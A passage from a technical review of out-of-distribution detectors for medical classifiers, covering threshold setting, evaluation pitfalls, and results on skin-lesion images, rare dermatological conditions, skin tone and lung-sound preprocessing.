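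The threshold must be set on inputs that were not used to train the classifier or to compute the detector's means, covariance or ranges. The original Gram detector, for example, gives every training image a total deviation of 0, because its ranges include all the training values. A threshold set on those images would also be 0, and the detector would reject any new image with even one value outside its range.

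The developer should also split the data by patient. Two photographs of one person's skin, taken with the same camera in the same light, tend to resemble each other more than photographs of two different people. If one is in the training set and the other in the held-out set, the held-out image resembles the training data more than a new patient's image would. The threshold is then too low, and the detector rejects more than 5% of new patients' images. Park and colleagues report an 80/20 split between training and test data, but not whether they split by patient.

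Even with a clean split, the 95% is an estimate of the share of new inputs that the detector will accept. If the n held-out inputs are independent, that share has a standard error of about √(0.95 × 0.05/n), which is 1.5 percentage points for 200 inputs and 0.5 for 2,000. A detector with a threshold set on 200 inputs could therefore accept from about 92% to 98% of new ones.

Several recordings from one patient give less information about the false-alarm rate than the same number from different patients. Suppose 200 recordings come from 20 patients, ten from each, and false alarms on the same patient's recordings have a correlation of 0.5. The 200 recordings then give as much information as about 36 independent ones, and the standard error rises to 3.6 percentage points.

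The 95% level is a convention, and a clinic may prefer another. Accepting 99% of ordinary inputs would cut false alarms from 50 to 10 per 1,000, but the detector would miss more OOD inputs. A 99% threshold also takes more data to set, because with 200 held-out inputs it depends on the two or three highest scores.

The threshold, layers, layer weights and perturbation size should stay the same for every OOD test set. Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023) argue for this in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, because a system in use has a single threshold and nobody knows which unfamiliar inputs it will meet. They allow tuning on in-distribution data or on a separate OOD set kept out of the final test.

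### What an alarm is worth

The share of alarms that are correct depends heavily on how common OOD inputs are. The table shows this share for 1,000 inputs and a detector that accepts 95% of the in-distribution ones. The detection rates of 95% and 26% are roughly what Park and colleagues measured for the Gram detector on faces and on ISIC 2017.

| OOD inputs per 1,000 | Detection rate | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right | OOD inputs missed |
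|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 95% | 95 | 45 | 68% | 5 |
| 100 | 26% | 26 | 45 | 37% | 74 |
| 10 | 95% | 9.5 | 49.5 | 16% | 0.5 |

With 100 OOD inputs among 1,000, the better detector raises 140 alarms and the weaker one 71. Of the 929 inputs the weaker detector accepts, 74 (8%) are OOD, which is only slightly less than the 10% there would be without a detector. Only 0.6% of the inputs the better detector accepts are OOD.

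If only ten of the 1,000 inputs are OOD, five in six alarms are false, even though the detector is as good as before. For half of its alarms to be right, it would have to accept about 99% of in-distribution inputs and still catch 95% of OOD inputs. A developer therefore needs a rough estimate of how often users will send OOD inputs, which a benchmark cannot provide.

### Choosing OOD inputs for the test

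A detector's results on one kind of OOD input don't reliably predict its results on another. Cao, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *A Benchmark of Medical Out of Distribution Detection*, tested popular methods on chest X-rays, photographs of the back of the eye and tissue slides. Methods that did well on some kinds of OOD image failed on images close to the training data.

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Medical Applications*, Zadorozhny, Thoral and colleagues (2021) suggest building realistic near-OOD groups from a hospital's own records. Their examples come from intensive care, where a model predicted whether a discharged patient would die or need readmission. The first group contains patients whom the study's entry criteria exclude for fixed reasons, such as age. The second contains patients excluded for reasons that can change, such as still being on a ventilator. The third contains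 patients with a disease that was missing or rare in the training data.

If the hospital has enough excluded patients, the developer can score them with the existing detector. Otherwise, they must withhold a group from the training data and fit a new detector. Zadorozhny and colleagues tried six detectors, none of them based on Mahalanobis distance or Gram matrices. On COVID-19 patients, the best had an AUROC above 90%, while three others were only somewhat above 70%.

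They also tested whether scores rose as patients became less like the training data, which came from each patient's last day in intensive care. Five of the six detectors separated patients better the further those patients were from discharge. A skin-image developer could run a similar check with steadily darker or blurrier photographs.

Withholding a class is easy to get wrong. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) tested a detector on scanned documents, with memos as the OOD class, and reported an AUROC of 32.6%, far below chance. The memos were still in the data used to train the classifier and fit the detector, so scoring them as in-distribution was correct. Deleting them and retraining raised the AUROC to 91.1%. The AUROC of a plain Mahalanobis score rose from 55.5% to 93.7%.

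Withholding dermatofibroma from a skin model would likewise mean retraining the classifier on six classes. The test would then evaluate the detector on a slightly different network from the one in the app.

Balachandran proposes a way to check whether a supposed OOD class has leaked into the training data, without retraining the network. The tester trains a simple linear classifier to separate that class from the others. If the classifier separates them almost perfectly while every detector has an AUROC below 65%, the class has probably leaked. In trials with CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the check flagged 18 of 20 leaked classes and 1 of 32 clean ones.

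### How tests flatter a detector

Most testing errors, unlike leaked classes, make a detector look better than it is. A common one is tuning the detector on the same OOD data used to test it. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, measured how much this can improve a Mahalanobis detector's results. They reduced the features of four ImageNet-trained networks to between 32 and 256 directions, computed from in-distribution and OOD images together. For each OOD dataset, they kept the number of directions that gave the highest AUROC.

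This raised the AUROC by more than 10 points on average, but the gain did not carry over to other data. With one image transformer, the directions chosen for one OOD dataset made detection worse on photographs of textures and of plant and animal species. A developer who tuned on the test images would report an improvement that a clinic could not expect.

It is unclear whether this affected Park and colleagues' Mahalanobis results. They tuned the perturbation size to 0 for the skin and Parkinson's models and 0.0005 for the lung model, so perturbation cannot explain the results on the first two. However, they do not explain how they weighted the scores from different layers. If they fitted the weights to OOD samples, the Mahalanobis detection rates are probably too high. The heading above their results, "Validation on OOD Samples", could mean that they did. But it also covers the Gram and energy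 results, which need no OOD samples for fitting, so it may only mean that they tested on OOD data.

Another error is to choose the threshold after seeing the OOD scores, as Park and colleagues do when they compute detection accuracy. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues point out that other papers use "detection accuracy" to mean accuracy at a fixed acceptance rate. They tested ODIN with thresholds chosen in three ways, using a network trained on CIFAR-10.

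| Data used to choose the threshold | CIFAR-10 images wrongly flagged | TinyImageNet images missed | SVHN images missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each OOD test set separately | 4.7% and 18.5% | 4.7% | 18.5% |
| CIFAR-10 only, accepting 95% | 5.0% | 4.3% | 50.9% |
| CIFAR-100, as a separate OOD set | 19.6% | 0.5% | 17.0% |

The detector missed 18.5% of SVHN images with a threshold fitted to SVHN and 50.9% with one that accepted 95% of ordinary images. With the threshold chosen on CIFAR-100, it caught more SVHN images but also rejected almost a fifth of the ordinary ones.

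A detector with a high AUROC can also be sensitive to small errors in the threshold. An AUROC of 100% means that at least one threshold separates the test groups perfectly, but the gap between the groups' scores may be tiny. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues recommend plotting both error rates against the threshold to show how quickly they rise when the threshold is slightly off.

Tests that use mostly far-OOD inputs produce high average detection rates. Park and colleagues' Gram detector detected about 95% of faces, 95% of CIFAR-10 images and 26% of ISIC 2017 images, an average of 72%. Adding another set with a 95% detection rate would raise the average to 78% without any change to the detector. Reporting each set separately is more informative.

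Averages over patients can also hide poor performance on a small group. If a detector accepts 97% of images from a group that makes up 90% of the data and 77% from the remaining 10%, its overall acceptance rate is 95%. The smaller group could be images of patients with a rare diagnosis or a particular skin tone, or images taken with an older camera.

Performance can differ just as much between clinics. *Understanding Silent Failures in Medical Image Classification* (Bungert, Kobelke and Jaeger, 2023) compared confidence scores, which are meant to be low when a classifier is wrong. On skin images, one score beat all the others when the unfamiliar clinic was a New York hospital but did poorly when it was in Barcelona, and averaging the two results hid this difference.

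A detector can also look good because it is compared with a weakened baseline. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, found that rounding errors weaken the softmax baseline. In standard 32-bit arithmetic, many very high probabilities round to exactly 1, so they can no longer be ranked. For an image transformer on CIFAR-10, switching to 64-bit arithmetic raised the baseline's AUROC for detecting wrong answers from 85.9% to 94.9%.

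### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong answers

More fundamentally, even a fair test of OOD detection may not show whether a detector prevents wrong diagnoses, which is what clinics want. A detector can reject inputs that the classifier handles well and accept familiar-looking ones that the classifier gets wrong.

In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) simulated a perfect OOD detector by using the true labels to decide what was OOD. Across 18 tests with new classes, it typically missed more than 7% of the classifier's errors, because the classifier also made mistakes on in-distribution images. With altered images, it also rejected many correct answers. For instance, a CIFAR-10 classifier was still right 80% of the time at one level of added brightness, so if those images count as OOD, a perfect detector discards four correct answers for every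 wrong one.

An OOD detector would miss a much larger share of errors where OOD inputs are rare. If 100 of 1,000 inputs to the skin model were faces and the model were right on 92.05% of the rest, as it was on HAM10000, it would give 100 meaningless answers and about 72 wrong diagnoses. A perfect OOD detector would stop only the meaningless answers, which are 100 of about 172 errors. If only ten of the inputs were faces, it would stop 10 of about 89 errors.

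Guérin and colleagues also suggest fitting the detector only on training images that the classifier gets right. They tried this with Outside-the-Box, a detector that stores the smallest and largest training values of each feature. The share of errors it caught rose from 75% to 77%, with almost no loss of precision. Removing misclassified images might also help the Gram detector, because such images can widen its ranges for the wrong class, but Guérin and colleagues did not test this.

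Jaeger and colleagues propose judging detectors directly by the classifier's errors on the inputs they accept. Their measure, the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC), averages that error rate over all thresholds. Suppose a classifier gets one of five inputs wrong. If the detector ranks the misclassified input as the most suspicious, the error rate is 0% when it accepts one to four inputs and 20% when it accepts all five, so the AURC is 4%. If it ranks that input as the least suspicious, the error rates for one to five accepted inputs are 100%, 50%, 33%, 25% and 20%, and the AURC is 46%.

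They compared many scores in this way, including a Mahalanobis score on the features of an image transformer. The table shows some of the results, where lower values are better. CAMELYON is a set of tissue images.

| Training data | Test | AURC, highest softmax probability | AURC, Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAMELYON | No shift | 0.01% | 0.12% |
| CAMELYON | Covariate shift | 6.3% | 9.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | Corrupted images | 1.0% | 1.6% |
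| CIFAR-10 | New classes from TinyImageNet | 20.8% | 18.5% |
| SVHN | New classes from CIFAR-10 | 5.3% | 4.9% |

The Mahalanobis score did better than the softmax baseline in most tests with new classes, but worse on ordinary and altered images of known classes. No method beat the baseline in all the tests. An app that receives both new and known classes may therefore need a Mahalanobis or Gram score to detect inputs such as faces and traffic noise, and the softmax probability to flag doubtful diagnoses.

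Studies on medical images have had similar results. *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (2022) found no advanced confidence score that consistently beat the softmax baseline across its datasets. Bungert and colleagues reached the same conclusion for existing methods on skin images, chest X-rays, lung scans and cell microscopy.

The softmax baseline can still fail badly. In Bungert and colleagues' test on skin images, its AURC was 0.5% without a shift and 0.8% on images from new clinics, but 49.3% on types of lesion missing from the training data. The best score they tried still had an AURC of 45.5% on those lesions. They did not test Mahalanobis or Gram detectors, so it is unclear whether these would have caught more of the errors.

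Li and colleagues go further and argue that detectors based on a classifier's features cannot reliably recognise OOD inputs. Such a detector measures whether an input's features are unusual, not whether the input comes from another source. In one experiment, they trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks and used dogs as the OOD class. The network had not been trained to tell dogs from cats, so their features overlapped heavily, and the Mahalanobis detector's AUROC was only 53.7%.

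A linear classifier trained on both in-distribution and OOD features gives an estimate of the best possible result. On hard datasets, even this classifier could not fully separate the two groups, and the remaining error is called irreducible. This error fell slowly as networks got larger. The largest network tested, trained on internet-scale data, still had an irreducible error of more than 5% on the hardest comparison.

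There seem to be few direct replies to this argument. Balachandran describes the memo result as complementary to it, because a leaked class is a fault in one test that a better procedure can remove. After correcting that fault, though, Balachandran still found much the same gap as Li and colleagues. In 19 clean tests, a classifier that had seen OOD labels reached AUROCs of 87% to 100%, and no detector without such labels matched it.

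The argument is weaker against detectors that use several layers, because Li and colleagues studied the features just before the logits. An error that is irreducible with those features may be avoidable with features from earlier layers. Anthony and Kamnitsas's pacemaker results are consistent with this, but finding their best layer required OOD images, a requirement Li and colleagues also criticize.

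They also advise developers to decide whether they want to detect a shift or cope with it. For images from another hospital, they often prefer a classifier that still works on them to a detector that rejects them. An image of a face has no correct diagnosis, so rejecting it is right even if the detector only measures unusual features.

When an OOD set has diagnoses, a developer can compare the classifier's accuracy on accepted and rejected inputs. Park and colleagues say they measured accuracy on the near-OOD inputs that their detectors accepted, but their paper does not give the results. The skin model classified 74.00% of ISIC 2017 images correctly, and the Gram detector rejected 25.90% of the images. The model's accuracy on the accepted images could therefore be anywhere from 64.9%, if it classified every rejected image correctly, to 99.9%, if it misclassified them all.

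## Detection on skin-lesion images

Both detectors flagged nearly all the images that did not show skin lesions, but they flagged few of the lesion images from another dataset. The table gives Park and colleagues' results for the skin model trained on HAM10000, with standard deviations over five runs.

| OOD test set | Mahalanobis, detection rate at 95% acceptance | Mahalanobis, AUROC | Gram, detection rate at 95% acceptance | Gram, AUROC |
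|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face | 100.00% ± 0.00 | 99.98% | 95.01% ± 1.48 | 98.20% |
| CIFAR-10 | 99.83% ± 0.18 | 99.90% | 95.14% ± 1.43 | 98.66% |
| ISIC 2017 | 10.13% ± 2.61 | 58.21% | 25.90% ± 1.22 | 81.14% |

The Gram detector missed about five of the 102 faces and the Mahalanobis detector missed none. However, a detector that misses 3% of faces in general would have about a 4% chance of catching all 102. The portraits are frontal views from a single research collection, so they probably vary less than the pictures that users would upload by mistake. CIFAR-10 may also be an easy test. Its pictures are only 32 pixels wide and look blurred when enlarged, so the detectors may have reacted partly to the blur.

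On ISIC 2017, the Mahalanobis detector caught only about 10% of the images, compared with the 5% that random flagging would catch. Even the energy score, which caught no faces, had a higher AUROC on this set (76.20%). The Gram detector did best, but some of its advantage over the Mahalanobis detector may come from the choice of layers. Park and colleagues applied the Gram detector to all hidden layers but took Mahalanobis scores only at the ends of the network's dense blocks, the groups of layers that make up a DenseNet.

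### Overlap between the ISIC datasets

A low detection rate is a failure only if the images are out of distribution. The International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC) publishes datasets for its yearly challenges, and many images appear in more than one of them. In *Analysis of the ISIC image datasets*, Cassidy, Kendrick and colleagues (2022) compared the sets from 2016 to 2020 and removed 14,310 duplicates from 71,372 training images. Of the 35 papers using ISIC data that they surveyed, only five mentioned removing duplicates.

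Cassidy and colleagues do not separately count the images shared by ISIC 2017 and HAM10000, but their other figures limit how many there could be. HAM10000 makes up the whole 2018 training set. The 2019 training set includes about 2,000 shrunken images, and 1,283 of these have the same identification code as an image in the ISIC 2017 training set. None has the same code as an image in the 2018 training set. If images keep their codes, those 1,283 are not in HAM10000, so at most 717 of the 2,000 ISIC 2017 training images (36%) could be. This limit is approximate because they also found some duplicates with different file names.

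The Gram detector assigns a total deviation of 0 to an exact copy of a training image, so it can never flag one. If 36% of the ISIC 2017 images were such copies, the detector would have flagged 25.90%/0.64 ≈ 40% of the others.

The AUROC suggests a smaller overlap. Copies with a deviation of 0 would score below almost every held-out lesion image, so with 36% copies, the AUROC could not be much above 64%. The measured AUROC of 81.14% allows at most about 19% copies, provided that the in-distribution test images were not training images. The detection rate for the remaining images would then be at most 32% for the Gram detector and 12% for the Mahalanobis detector, so overlap alone cannot explain the low rates.

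A more likely reason is that the two datasets are very similar. ISIC 2017 contains dermatoscope images of melanomas, moles and seborrheic keratoses, all of which fit HAM10000's classes. Yet the classifier's accuracy fell to 74.00% on these images. Cassidy and colleagues count 374 melanomas among the 2,000 lesions, so always answering "benign" would have been right 81% of the time. A warning would have been useful, even though the images resemble those in HAM10000.

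*Investigating the Quality of DermaMNIST and Fitzpatrick17k Dermatological Image Datasets* examines HAM10000 and two other collections, and reports duplicates, mislabelled images and leakage between training and test data. If Park and colleagues' 80/20 split put pictures of the same lesion in both parts, their thresholds were too low and the detection rates in the table are too high.

### Six kinds of unfamiliar image

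Park and colleagues based their skin model on a DenseNet-121 from Pacheco and colleagues, who had tested both detectors a year earlier on a wider range of images. Pacheco and colleagues trained four networks on ISIC 2019, which has 25,331 training images in eight classes and includes HAM10000. The networks were a DenseNet-121, a MobileNet-v2 (a small network designed for phones), a ResNet-50 and a VGGNet-16.

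The skin-lesion experiments used six out-of-distribution (OOD) sets. Derm-Skin contains dermatoscope images of other skin, and Clin-Skin contains ordinary photographs of healthy skin. The ImageNet set contains everyday photographs, and NCT contains microscope images of stained tissue. As their names suggest, B-box and B-box-70 contain images partly covered by a box, with a larger area covered in B-box-70. The table shows detection rates at 95% acceptance, with averages calculated from the published rates for the four networks.

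| OOD test set | DenseNet-121: Mahalanobis | DenseNet-121: Gram | DenseNet-121: Gram-OOD* | Four-network average: Mahalanobis | Four-network average: Gram | Four-network average: Gram-OOD* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Derm-Skin | 45.7% | 78.0% | 76.1% | 36.7% | 74.8% | 74.9% |
| Clin-Skin | 68.6% | 82.8% | 83.1% | 70.2% | 81.5% | 83.5% |
| ImageNet | 92.0% | 80.7% | 88.4% | 86.6% | 82.3% | 87.1% |
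| B-box | 92.0% | 88.0% | 88.1% | 91.0% | 87.5% | 95.2% |
| B-box-70 | 100% | 99.9% | 100% | 97.9% | 100% | 100% |
| NCT | 91.6% | 98.9% | 99.9% | 89.6% | 99.5% | 100% |

Gram-OOD*, the simplified version with rescaled values, beat the original Gram detector in 16 of the 24 comparisons, tied in three and lost in five. Its largest gains were on B-box. On Derm-Skin it was slightly worse on three of the four networks.

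The Mahalanobis detector did worst on the Derm-Skin images, accepting more than half of them with the DenseNet-121 and more than two thirds with the VGGNet-16. A user can easily take such an image by pointing the lens at the wrong spot. On ImageNet and B-box pictures, the Mahalanobis detector beat the original Gram detector with three of the four networks. Park and colleagues likewise found that the Mahalanobis detector was better on everyday photographs and worse on dermatoscope images.

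The way Pacheco and colleagues tuned the Mahalanobis detector may have contributed to this pattern. Fitting the detector's layer weights requires OOD images. They describe their results as "unbiased" in their presentation without defining the word, but they probably mean that they fitted the weights on images other than those in the test. If the fitting images were mostly far-OOD, the fitting would have favoured layers that separate objects from lesions, which may not be the best for recognising plain skin.

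Plain skin may also be hard to detect because it has little texture, which may weaken many of the network's responses at once. Suppose a layer has 100 channels, and each pair has a correlation of 0.8 because images with strong contrast raise all the channels and pale images lower them all. The variance along this shared direction is then 1 + 99 × 0.8 = 80.2. A patch of skin that lowers every channel by three standard deviations adds only 100 × 9/80.2 = 11 to the squared Mahalanobis distance. Ordinary images have squared distances of about 100, give or take 14, so the patch would not stand out.

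The Gram detector checks each value against its own range. If the lowest values in the predicted class's training images were 2.5 standard deviations below the mean, all 100 channels would fall outside their ranges. An object in an everyday photograph can instead produce values that are each within range but unusual in combination. The Mahalanobis distance rises sharply for such combinations, but the Gram detector can miss them. Stained tissue is nearly all texture, which may be why both Gram detectors did so well on NCT. No published study has tested these explanations on skin classifiers, but a developer could test them by comparing the channel values for plain skin and lesions.

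### Unknown diagnoses

The test set of the ISIC 2019 challenge included lesions that belonged to none of the eight training classes, and entrants had to recognise them as unknown. According to *Anomaly detection for skin lesion images using replicator neural networks* (2021), no entrant reached satisfactory specificity on the unknown class. Some ignored the problem, and the others seem to have relied on their classifiers' softmax outputs.

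Pacheco and colleagues tested their detectors on the same task. The table shows AUROCs.

| Network | Mahalanobis | Gram | Gram-OOD* |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | 52.3% | 67.3% | 69.3% |
| MobileNet-v2 | 52.9% | 68.7% | 69.5% |
| ResNet-50 | 56.1% | 70.4% | 70.2% |
| VGGNet-16 | 54.1% | 66.9% | 69.5% |

The Mahalanobis detector was barely better than chance. Gram-OOD* was clearly better, but with the DenseNet-121 it still ranked a known lesion as more suspicious than an unknown one in about three of every ten pairs. Its average precision (the share of alarms that are correct, averaged over thresholds) was 31.1%, compared with 20.1% for the Mahalanobis detector. On a test set with this mix of lesions, about two in three Gram-OOD* alarms would be false.

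Simple scores can do better than elaborate ones on such inputs. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Dermatology using Input Perturbation and Subset Scanning*, Kim, Tadesse and colleagues (2021) trained a DenseNet-121 on ISIC 2019, leaving out dermatofibromas and vascular lesions to serve as unknown diseases. They also tested it on SD-198, which contains photographs of 198 skin diseases taken mostly with ordinary cameras and phones.

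Their detector, subset scanning, looks for groups of unusually strong responses in a layer. For each response, it computes a p-value:

p = (number of background images with a response at least as strong + 1)/(M + 1)

where M is the number of background images, taken from the training data. In a layer with 1,000 responses, about 50 of an ordinary image's p-values would be below 0.05. If 120 were, the image would get a high score. The detector searches for the group of responses with the most surprising set of low p-values. Sorting the p-values first means that it has to check at most 1,000 groups instead of all 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible ones.

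Kim and colleagues also perturbed each image before scanning it. The table shows AUROCs for three of their methods.

| Score | SD-198 | Dermatofibroma | Vascular lesions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest softmax probability | 74.4% | 80.9% | 73.2% |
| ODIN | 74.5% | 72.3% | 65.3% |
| Subset scanning, all layers, with perturbation | 91.0% | 47.6% | 40.4% |

Scanning all layers worked well on photographs taken with different equipment but was worse than chance on the unknown diseases, where the softmax baseline was best. The unknown lesions came from the same dataset as the training images, so the early layers probably produced similar features for known and unknown lesions. The differences that matter for a diagnosis may appear only near the output.

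The 91.0% may be too high, because Kim and colleagues used OOD images to choose the size of the perturbation. They chose a size at which the softmax score had an AUROC of 50% on both kinds of OOD image, although they describe the method as needing no prior knowledge of such images. The perturbation was essential, since scanning the first convolutional layer gave an AUROC of 41.6% on SD-198 without it and 85.4% with it.

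### Training on examples of rare conditions

All the detectors above work on an already trained classifier. Roy, Ren and colleagues (2021), in *Does Your Dermatology Classifier Know What It Doesn't Know?*, instead trained the classifier on examples of rare conditions so that it might recognise rare conditions it had never seen.

The dataset contained 14,427 cases from 17 clinics in California and Hawaii, each with up to six photographs taken with ordinary digital cameras. These photographs vary more in lighting, background and body part than dermatoscope images do, and they include rashes, hair loss and nail conditions. The 26 most common conditions, each with at least 100 cases, were the known classes. The other 199 conditions, some with only one case, were treated as outliers.

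Roy and colleagues split the data so that no outlier condition or patient appeared in more than one set. The training set had 68 outlier conditions, the validation set 66 and the test set 65. The test is therefore harder than normal use, where the training data would include some of the rare conditions.

The classifier has 94 outputs, one for each of the 26 common conditions and the 68 rare ones in the training set. Its OOD score is the sum of the 68 rare-condition probabilities. During training, it minimises

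L = L_fine + λ · L_coarse

L_fine is −log of the probability given to the correct condition, and L_coarse is −log of the probability given to the correct group, common or rare. The best value of λ was 0.1. If the network gives a rare training case a probability of 0.2 for its true condition, 0.5 for the other rare conditions together and 0.3 for the common ones, then L_fine is 1.61, L_coarse is 0.36, the total loss is 1.65 and the OOD score is 0.7. The network can reduce L_coarse for this case by raising the probability of any rare condition. This is meant to help with a new disease that resembles several rare conditions a little but none closely.

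Roy and colleagues compared this method with others on the same ResNet. Outlier exposure trains the classifier to give each class the same probability on the rare cases. The "reject bucket" puts all rare conditions into one extra class. A lower false positive rate is better.

| Method | Trains on rare cases | AUROC | False positive rate at 95% TPR | Accuracy on common conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
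| Mahalanobis | No | 68.1% | 90.4% | 69.1% |
| Highest softmax probability | No | 72.1% | 81.3% | 69.1% |
| Outlier exposure | Yes | 72.9% | 81.0% | 68.2% |
| Reject bucket | Yes | 75.6% | 72.3% | 72.8% |
| Separate rare classes, λ = 0 | Yes | 78.3% | 72.9% | 75.6% |
| Separate rare classes, λ = 0.1 | Yes | 79.4% | 65.9% | 74.0% |

Giving each rare condition its own output produced most of the improvement over the reject bucket. Adding the coarse loss raised the AUROC by about another point and cut the false positive rate by seven points. But with too much of it (λ = 1), the AUROC fell to 71.3% and accuracy to 50.5%.

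The Mahalanobis score again did worse than softmax. Roy and colleagues attribute this to a poor fit, because some classes had too few cases to fit a 512-dimensional Gaussian. A shared covariance matrix with some shrinkage should largely avoid this problem. Roy and colleagues also used only the last hidden layer, which was a poor choice on chest X-rays too. Their result is therefore weak evidence against a Mahalanobis detector that uses several layers and a well-estimated covariance.

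Training on rare conditions requires many labelled cases. Roy and colleagues measured how the AUROC changed with the number of rare cases in the training set.

| Rare conditions in training | Rare cases in training | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (softmax score) | 0 | 72.1% |
| 17 | 230 | 73.1% |
| 34 | 483 | 77.4% |
| 51 | 768 | 78.7% |
| 68 | 1,111 | 79.4% |

The first 230 cases added one point, about as much as the results varied between training runs. The next 253 added more than four. Roy and colleagues see no plateau and expect further gains from more data, but the last two steps added only 1.3 and 0.7 points, so additional cases may yield smaller and smaller gains.

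The table doesn't include the 1,082 rare cases from 66 other conditions that Roy and colleagues used to choose settings and decide when to stop training. Altogether, developing the classifier took 2,193 rare cases, about 18% of the development data, and several dermatologists had to diagnose each one. A small developer is unlikely to have such a collection.

Even after retraining, the network would miss many unseen conditions. If "95% TPR" means accepting 95% of common conditions, a false positive rate of 65.9% means the detector catches 34.1% of the unseen ones. Roy and Ren (2022), in *Does Your Medical Image Classifier Know What It Doesn’t Know?*, propose a way to estimate how useful this is. They assign a penalty of one point for a wrong diagnosis of a common condition, one for naming a common condition when the patient has an unknown one, and half a point for withholding an answer on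 a common condition.

Suppose 200 of 1,000 patients have unseen conditions, similar to the 20% share of rare conditions in the dataset. With an accuracy of 74% on the other 800, the classifier alone would misdiagnose 208 of them and all 200 patients with unseen conditions, for a total of 408 errors. With the detector, it would withhold an answer on 40 common cases. If accuracy stayed at 74% on the other 760, it would misdiagnose 198 of them, along with 132 patients with unseen conditions. Counting each withheld answer on a common case as half an error, the total would be 350, or 14% less. Most of that total would come from misdiagnoses of common conditions.

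### Features from pretrained networks

Roy and colleagues also tested whether better features would help detection. They started training from four networks. The first was pretrained on ImageNet, and the second, BiT-L, on a much larger collection of everyday photographs. The other two, SimCLR and MICLe, had further training on 271,433 unlabelled skin images, mainly from skin cancer clinics in Australia and New Zealand. SimCLR learns to give similar features to altered copies of the same picture, and MICLe to different pictures of the same case.

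| Starting network | AUROC, reject bucket | AUROC, separate rare classes | Accuracy, reject bucket | Accuracy, separate rare classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 74.7% | 77.0% | 72.0% | 69.7% |
| BiT-L | 75.6% | 79.4% | 72.8% | 74.0% |
| SimCLR | 75.2% | 77.2% | 74.3% | 69.0% |
| MICLe | 76.7% | 78.8% | 74.4% | 70.7% |

Pretraining on skin images gave no clear advantage for detection. The best single network, BiT-L with separate rare classes, was pretrained only on everyday photographs before Roy and colleagues trained it on the clinic cases. Compared with the reject bucket, separate rare classes improved detection with all four networks but lowered accuracy on common conditions with three of them. Roy and colleagues had selected the version of each network with the best detection on the validation set, which was not always the most accurate one.

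Combining networks helped more. The best group of five, selected from 40 by validation performance, had three BiT-L and two MICLe networks and reached an AUROC of 83.0%, a false positive rate of 61.4% and an accuracy of 76.3%. The two kinds of pretraining may have produced complementary features. However, an app using this group would have to run five large networks on each case.

Larger skin models such as PanDerm are newer than all of these studies. Their features might separate rare conditions better, but a developer would need to test this on conditions missing from both the pretraining data and the classifier's training data. Such conditions can be hard to find when the pretraining collection is very large.

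### Differences between skin tones

Park and colleagues warn that a detector might reject images of darker skin if the classifier was trained mostly on pale skin. Kim and colleagues looked for such differences by estimating skin tone from the healthy part of each picture. They used the individual typology angle:

ITA = arctan((L − 50)/b) × 180/π

where L is the skin's average brightness and b its average yellowness. They called skin light above 41°, intermediate from 28° to 41° and dark at 28° or below. The table shows AUROCs on SD-198, with the number of OOD images in each group.

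| Score | Light (986) | Intermediate (1,278) | Dark (326) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest softmax probability | 75.8% | 73.7% | 73.2% |
| ODIN | 76.2% | 73.8% | 72.1% |
| Subset scanning, all layers, with perturbation | 89.3% | 92.0% | 92.3% |

The differences between light and dark skin were small, and their direction depended on the method, but they were larger for unknown diseases. ODIN's AUROC for vascular lesions was 64.0% on light skin and 89.4% on dark skin, but the dark group had only nine images of these lesions. It had ten of dermatofibroma, so a single image could change the AUROC for that disease by up to ten percentage points. Across all methods and OOD sets, detection was better on dark skin in 13 of 18 comparisons. Kim and colleagues suggest that the lack of dark skin in the training set may partly explain this, but they also consider it possible that the diseases look different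 on dark skin.

If dark skin itself raises the score, the detector will catch more unknown diseases in patients with dark skin but also reject more of their ordinary moles, so better detection may not benefit them overall. Kim and colleagues grouped only the OOD images by skin tone, so we can't tell from their results how many false alarms each group would get. The rates could differ greatly even with an overall acceptance rate of 95%.

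Lighting complicates such comparisons because the typology angle depends on the brightness of the photograph. Skin with L = 65 and b = 15 has an angle of 45° and counts as light. If a dimmer photograph lowers L to 57 with b unchanged, the angle falls to 25° and the same skin counts as dark. Lighting varies widely in SD-198, so some of its "dark" images may be underexposed pictures of lighter skin, and underexposure may itself raise the OOD score. A more reliable test would use skin types recorded by clinicians and compare false-alarm rates on known diagnoses between groups, with enough patients in each group to measure a difference.

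## Detection on lung sounds and on Parkinson's motion data

Both detectors need only a network's features, so they work on sound and movement as well as on images. In Park and colleagues' tests, they flagged nearly all everyday sounds and movements but missed more than half of the lung recordings made with a different stethoscope.

### From a recording to a spectrogram

The lung model comes from *RespireNet* (Gairola, Tom and colleagues, 2020). Its input is one breathing cycle, an in-breath and an out-breath. The software resamples the recording to 4,000 readings per second, applies a band-pass filter to reduce heartbeat sounds and background speech, and scales the readings to between −1 and 1. It then cuts the sound into short pieces and computes each piece's energy at each frequency. Each piece becomes one column of a spectrogram.

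These steps limit the information a detector can use. A recording sampled 4,000 times per second can only represent frequencies up to 2,000 Hz, so the network never receives much of what distinguishes speech or traffic from breathing. Scaling removes differences in loudness, so a detector cannot flag a recording for being too quiet.

The rows of the spectrogram follow the mel scale, which gives more room to low frequencies. A common formula for it is

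m = 2595 · log₁₀(1 + f/700)

where f is the frequency in Hz. This puts 500 Hz at 607 and 2,000 Hz at 1,521. If the spectrogram starts at 0 Hz, the lowest quarter of the frequencies fills 40% of its height.

The network expects 7 seconds of sound, but the average breathing cycle lasts 2.7 seconds. Gairola and colleagues fill the gap with a neighbouring cycle from the same patient if that cycle is normal or has the same label, and otherwise repeat the original. An app has no label in advance, so it must fill the gap differently. Joins and repeats also leave patterns in a spectrogram, so the app's developer should set the detector's threshold on recordings prepared exactly as the app prepares them.

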